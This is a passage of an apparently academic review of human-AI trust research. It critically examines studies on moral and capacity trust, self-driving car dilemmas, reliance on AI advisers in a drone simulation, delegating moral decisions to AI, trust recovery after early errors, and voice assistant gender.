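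More recent researchers have generally kept measuring trust but split it into parts. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish how trustworthy a system seems from the attitude of trust and from trusting behaviour. They describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgments to a similar degree after advice from either. They also note that a widely used questionnaire mixes reliability and integrity in one scale. The experiment in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) suggests why that matters, because a robot's breaches of integrity did more harm to moral trust, while incompetence affected trust in its performance.

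The bets in the robot arm study partly address the third premise. Someone who bets money on the robot rather than a fair coin presumably thinks it has at least an even chance of success, so the midpoint of the scale has a meaning. The other points depend on self-rated confidence, and it is still hard to distinguish a 3 from a 4. Violette and colleagues call their measure "perceived reliability" rather than trust, which makes it more precise but leaves out the moral side of trust.

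*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) also supports the wider view of trust. It presents trust in AI as trust in the institutions and professionals around it, and treats distrust as a legitimate response to experiences such as surveillance or discrimination. On this view, a low trust score may be a reason to change the institution rather than the software.

### Self-driving cars and the trolley problem

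Surveys of what people want from self-driving cars also raise the question of how designers can use the answers. The best known, the Moral Machine experiment, collected millions of decisions about whether a car should stay on course or swerve, and so who should survive. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2024), Tolmeijer, Vicky Arpatzoglou, Luca Rossetto and Bernstein argue that such dilemmas mislead people about what these cars can do and what problems they face.

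The "survey" in the paper's subtitle is a questionnaire run in November 2021, not a literature review. Each participant saw eight pictured dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, with either unlimited time or 15 seconds to answer. The number of people at risk and the color of the traffic light varied between pictures. Participants could also choose "no preference", which the Moral Machine did not allow.

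Participants wanted the car to swerve in 62.5% of cases and to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. Time pressure made them more likely to choose swerving, but perspective made no significant difference. They then read six descriptions of self-driving cars. Crash statistics made them less willing to use a self-driving car, and a comparison with human drivers' crashes made them more willing.

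Tolmeijer and her co-authors criticize the expectations that such dilemmas are the main ethical problem for these cars, that a car can recognize everyone's characteristics in time and predict who will die, and that it has only two options. They also think people expect a car to make a fully reasoned decision in situations where they would excuse a human driver for acting on reflex.

The experiment shows that time pressure changes the answers, but its evidence on the other points is weaker. No group had only two options, so the evidence for the effect of adding a third comes from comparison with other studies. Everyone read the six descriptions in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each framing from the effect of what they had already read. The researchers also stress that no survey of preferences can show how a car ought to behave.

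They recommend more realistic scenarios, with more options and interactive 3D environments, and want policymakers to combine the public's answers with expert advice. They expect no consensus on the right decision in a crash and want the debate to shift to behavior that society considers unacceptable. People might agree on that more easily, but their questionnaire did not cover it.

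## Experiments on trust, reliance and responsibility

Participants in the self-driving car questionnaire faced each dilemma alone. In the drone experiment, *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer and colleagues paired participants with a human or AI expert and recorded how often they went along with the expert.

Earlier research suggested two opposite outcomes. One is algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over a machine's without good reason. For example, people lose trust faster in an AI that makes mistakes than in a human expert who does. The other is algorithm appreciation, a tendency to give more weight to a machine's advice, which laypeople have shown when forecasting which songs will be popular. Aversion is usually stronger when a task seems subjective, as ethical decisions may, so the researchers predicted that participants would trust the AI less than the human expert, hold it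 less responsible and follow it less often.

### The drone simulation

Participants played a drone operator in a simulation that the researchers built with professional game designers. After training with a mentor, some joined a search and rescue team, which had to deliver gas masks by drone following an explosion at a chemical factory. The others joined an air defence team and had to shoot down a terrorist drone heading for a full football stadium, knowing that this could kill people nearby.

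Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, in random order. Both experts were characters in the simulation, and the researchers kept the quality of their advice equal. For some participants, the expert gave advice and the participant decided (human-in-the-loop). For the rest, the expert decided and the participant could veto the decision (human-on-the-loop). All participants had 30 seconds for each decision and were told that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

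Of the 850 people who considered taking part through the online platform Prolific, the analysis included 428, who were 26 years old on average. The researchers excluded 141 people who failed a question about how the interface worked and 47 others who missed a deadline for a decision. These exclusions make the data cleaner but also remove the people most likely to go along with an expert because they did not know how to object or ran out of time.

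### One dilemma

In one rescue decision, the drone could land at a place with an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, or a 48% chance of saving 92. Multiplying the chance by the number of people gives the expected number of lives saved, which is the average if someone made the same choice many times:

- 0.83 × 34 ≈ 28.2
- 0.51 × 87 ≈ 44.4
- 0.48 × 92 ≈ 44.2

The last two options differ by about 0.2 lives saved on average, which few people could work out in 30 seconds. The first option saves far fewer people on average but is the most likely to succeed.

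The experts recommended the option with the best chance of success in half of the decisions and the one with the best expected result in the other half. Here the first rule leads to the 34 people and the second to the 87. Neither leads to the 92, although its expected result in lives is almost as good as that of the 87. A participant who preferred the 92 would therefore count as rejecting the expert under either rule.

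The defence version used the same numbers for people killed, so the first location now has the fewest expected deaths, 28 against 44, but also the highest chance that the shot kills people. Arithmetic is a much better guide to the choice here than in the rescue version.

The researchers chose the dilemmas that had divided people most in a pretest. They could make sure that no advice looked clearly wrong, but without a ground truth in ethics they could not say which advice was right. The experiment therefore shows how much people relied on an expert, but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

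### Moral trust and capacity trust

After the last decision, participants rated both experts side by side on a trust questionnaire. Some items measure capacity trust (trust in the expert's ability), and others, such as "sincere" and "has integrity", measure moral trust. Participants could mark any item "Does Not Fit", and the score is the average of the items they rated.

The table shows the average scores, along with the responsibility ratings discussed below. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

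| Measure | Human expert | AI expert | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.11 | 5.36 | 0.24 |
| Capacity trust | 5.15 | 5.66 | 0.52 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 | 0.30 |
| Moral responsibility | 4.39 | 2.64 | 1.0 |

The AI's higher capacity score probably reflects an opinion participants already held, since the two experts gave equally good advice. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest a "machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are more objective and less ideological than people. It probably also helped that the AI made no obvious mistakes, because mistakes often trigger aversion.

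The "Does Not Fit" answers are more informative about moral trust than the scores. On average, about 121 participants gave this answer to a given moral item for the AI, and about 45 did so for the human. More than a quarter of participants thus did not think that a word like "sincere" applied to the AI at all, which is different from thinking the AI insincere and close to the view of philosophers who reserve trust for persons. The AI's moral trust score leaves these answers out, so the modest gap in the table understates how differently people saw the two experts.

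The researchers call their first hypothesis partially confirmed because moral trust was lower for the AI. This is generous, since they had predicted less trust in the AI and overall trust in it was higher.

### How often people followed the experts

Participants counted as relying on an expert if their final choice matched the expert's. These are the shares who did so:

| Decision | Followed the human | Followed the AI |
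|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 48% |
| Second | 51% | 45% |
| Third | 54% | 61% |
| Fourth | 57% | 62% |

Across all four decisions, participants followed the human and the AI about equally often (53% and 54% of the time). They accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often only in the last two, but the paper's abstract reports this result without that limit.

The significance tests are also hard to reconcile with the percentages. The researchers report that the five-point gap in the fourth decision is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but the six-point gap in the second is not (p = 0.454). Even so, participants clearly did not avoid the AI, which counts against the third hypothesis.

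It is less clear how much the experts influenced participants. No one made these decisions without an expert, so the figures include people who would have chosen the expert's option anyway. The simulation also preselected the expert's choice in both arrangements, so participants who disagreed had to change it.

That default may explain why having the expert decide rather than advise made no significant difference to trust or reliance. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that the debate about AI should focus less on control and more on how AI can improve people's ethical decisions. The result is too weak to support this conclusion, because the two arrangements were very similar, as the researchers admit, and the estimate for reliance is compatible with anything from no effect to one arrangement roughly doubling the odds. The researchers expect that taking the person out of the decision altogether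 would have a larger effect.

### Who is responsible

After each set of four decisions, participants rated how morally responsible each party was for the collateral damage, on a scale from 1 to 7. They held the human expert much more responsible (4.39) than the AI (2.64), which confirms the main part of the second hypothesis. The AI's programmer (3.69) and seller (3.81) fell in between. Participants held themselves equally responsible whether they worked with the human expert or the AI.

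The researchers had also predicted that the expert's autonomy would affect the human's responsibility more than the AI's, but it had no significant effect on either. It slightly affected the programmer's rating, and this effect varied with the scenario and with which expert came first.

Tolmeijer and colleagues interpret the ratings as a shift of responsibility from the AI to the people who make and sell it. On this reading, using an AI does not leave a complete "responsibility gap", where nobody can be held responsible. But they asked about the programmer and seller only in the AI condition, and did not ask about anyone behind the human expert, such as an instructor or a commanding officer. People may assign some responsibility to anyone a questionnaire lists. The ratings also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the programmer's rating of 3.69 does not necessarily represent responsibility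 shifted from the AI. Comparing the AI's rating with the human expert's avoids both problems.

The researchers worry that a person with little real control could become a scapegoat for an AI's decisions, but they also recommend using AI for ethical decisions only if a person carries the moral responsibility. These positions are in tension because requiring a person to be responsible creates scapegoats, unless that person also has the time and information to disagree. The researchers also suggest designing the system to state, when time is short, which value guided its advice, such as saving as many people as possible. This would help a little because the operator could judge whether she shares that value.

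### Delegating a real moral decision

The drone operators were mostly young, and no real lives depended on their decisions. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, tested a moral decision with real consequences on a wider range of people. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also delegate the choice to another participant or to an AI, a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. One in ten donations was real, except in a comparison group whose decision was hypothetical.

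Most people in both samples made the decision themselves, but more delegated it when the delegate was an AI than when it was a person. In a sample of 800, mostly students, 17% delegated to an AI and 6.75% to a person. In a sample of 4,843 people from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to an AI and 18.3% to a person. The preference for AI did not vary significantly with age, which slightly reduces the concern about how young the drone participants were.

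Delegating reduced people's sense of responsibility, and more so when the delegate was an AI. In the drone experiment, by contrast, participants felt equally responsible with either expert, but they could not hand over their responsibility because the researchers had told them it was theirs in every case. An AI may make people feel less responsible only when they can delegate the decision.

Hüholt also found that people rated the AI's ability higher when they could delegate to it and the donation was real. She argues that they adjust their beliefs to justify delegating. If so, some of the capacity trust in the drone experiment could also be a way to justify relying on the experts, since participants rated them only after eight decisions about who might live or die. Tolmeijer and her co-authors did not measure trust beforehand, so this cannot be tested with their data.

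Two further experiments by Hüholt, with 393 and 492 participants, are relevant to the suggestion that an AI should state its values. Participants saw an AI's decision in a moral or a neutral scenario and could read an explanation if they wished. Most read it, but they were less likely to do so when they agreed with the AI's decision. An operator who agrees with the advice may therefore never notice that the system based it on reasons she would reject.

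There is less evidence about language models. Hüholt found that people trusted ChatGPT less with human-like tasks than with computer-like ones. This resembles the lower moral trust in the drone experiment, although human-like tasks include much more than moral decisions. The cross-cultural study of moral advisers that Everett and colleagues describe is more relevant. As in the drone experiment, people's doubts about a machine's morality did little to stop them from following it.

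### Early mistakes and later trust

Reliance is easier to judge when a task has a right answer. For *Second chance for a first impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) built a housing website with an AI assistant and asked 201 people to use it in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches. In one, a student needed a shared room in Delft for at most €300 a month, at an address where he could register with the municipality. Only one of the twelve houses on the site met all the requirements, and finding it earned a bonus of 25 pence. Participants could look through the houses themselves or ask the assistant for a suggestion.

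The assistant was either right or wrong for a whole session, so three sessions gave eight possible sequences. The researchers assigned about 25 people to each. Participants who opened a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time when it was right and 15% of the time when it was wrong. Accepting a wrong house is clearly relying too much, so the researchers could count how often people did so, which was impossible with the drones.

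Participants rated their trust after every session. The best evidence that first impressions matter comes from the groups whose assistant was right in only one of the three sessions. Average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). The group that had it in the middle did not differ significantly from either. When the assistant was right in two of the three sessions, the order made no significant difference to trust. An early mistake therefore seems to matter less if the system is usually right.

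Tolmeijer and colleagues also found that an assistant that was right once and then wrong twice did not earn significantly less trust than one that was wrong once and then right twice. They take this as further support for the importance of first impressions. But a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two groups are alike, especially when the groups are small. Judging from the reported statistics, the trust analysis covered only about 19 people per group, partly because the researchers left out 26 participants who never used the assistant.

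Trust could also recover. In the group whose assistant started badly and then improved, trust rose after the second session and again after the third, although the researchers had predicted no significant recovery. They suggest that people forgive a system that seems to be learning. Better performance was enough to raise trust without an apology or explanation from the assistant.

Later research over longer periods has produced similar findings. Kahr's *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) combined experiments on legal decisions and delivery planning with interviews of logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and temporarily led them to rely on the AI too much or too little. People also became more tolerant of a system's errors as they became familiar with it.

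Kahr warns that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. In the housing experiment, trust recovered because the assistant had improved, but someone who has merely got used to a planning tool's errors could give the same answers on a trust questionnaire.

### The gender of a voice assistant

In *Female by Default?*, Tolmeijer, Zierau and colleagues (2021) ran an exploratory online experiment with 234 participants on how the pitch and gender of an assistant's voice affect the traits people ascribe to it and their trust in it. They compared high and low female and male voices in two kinds of task, and also included a gender-ambiguous voice.

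The researchers found implicit stereotyping. According to *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022), participants trusted female voices significantly more in assistance tasks than in compliance tasks. Trust in the gender-ambiguous voice did not differ significantly from trust in the gendered voices, which Tolmeijer and colleagues see as a sign that companies could use ambiguous voices.

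Companies should probably be more cautious about using gender-ambiguous voices. An experiment with 234 people can easily miss a small difference, and *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports a negative reaction in five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults. The voices made participants uneasy, and participants rated products less favourably when a narrator with an ambiguous voice described them. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because product ratings are not the same as trust. The later researchers think low familiarity best explains the effect. If so, it may fade as more people hear such voices.
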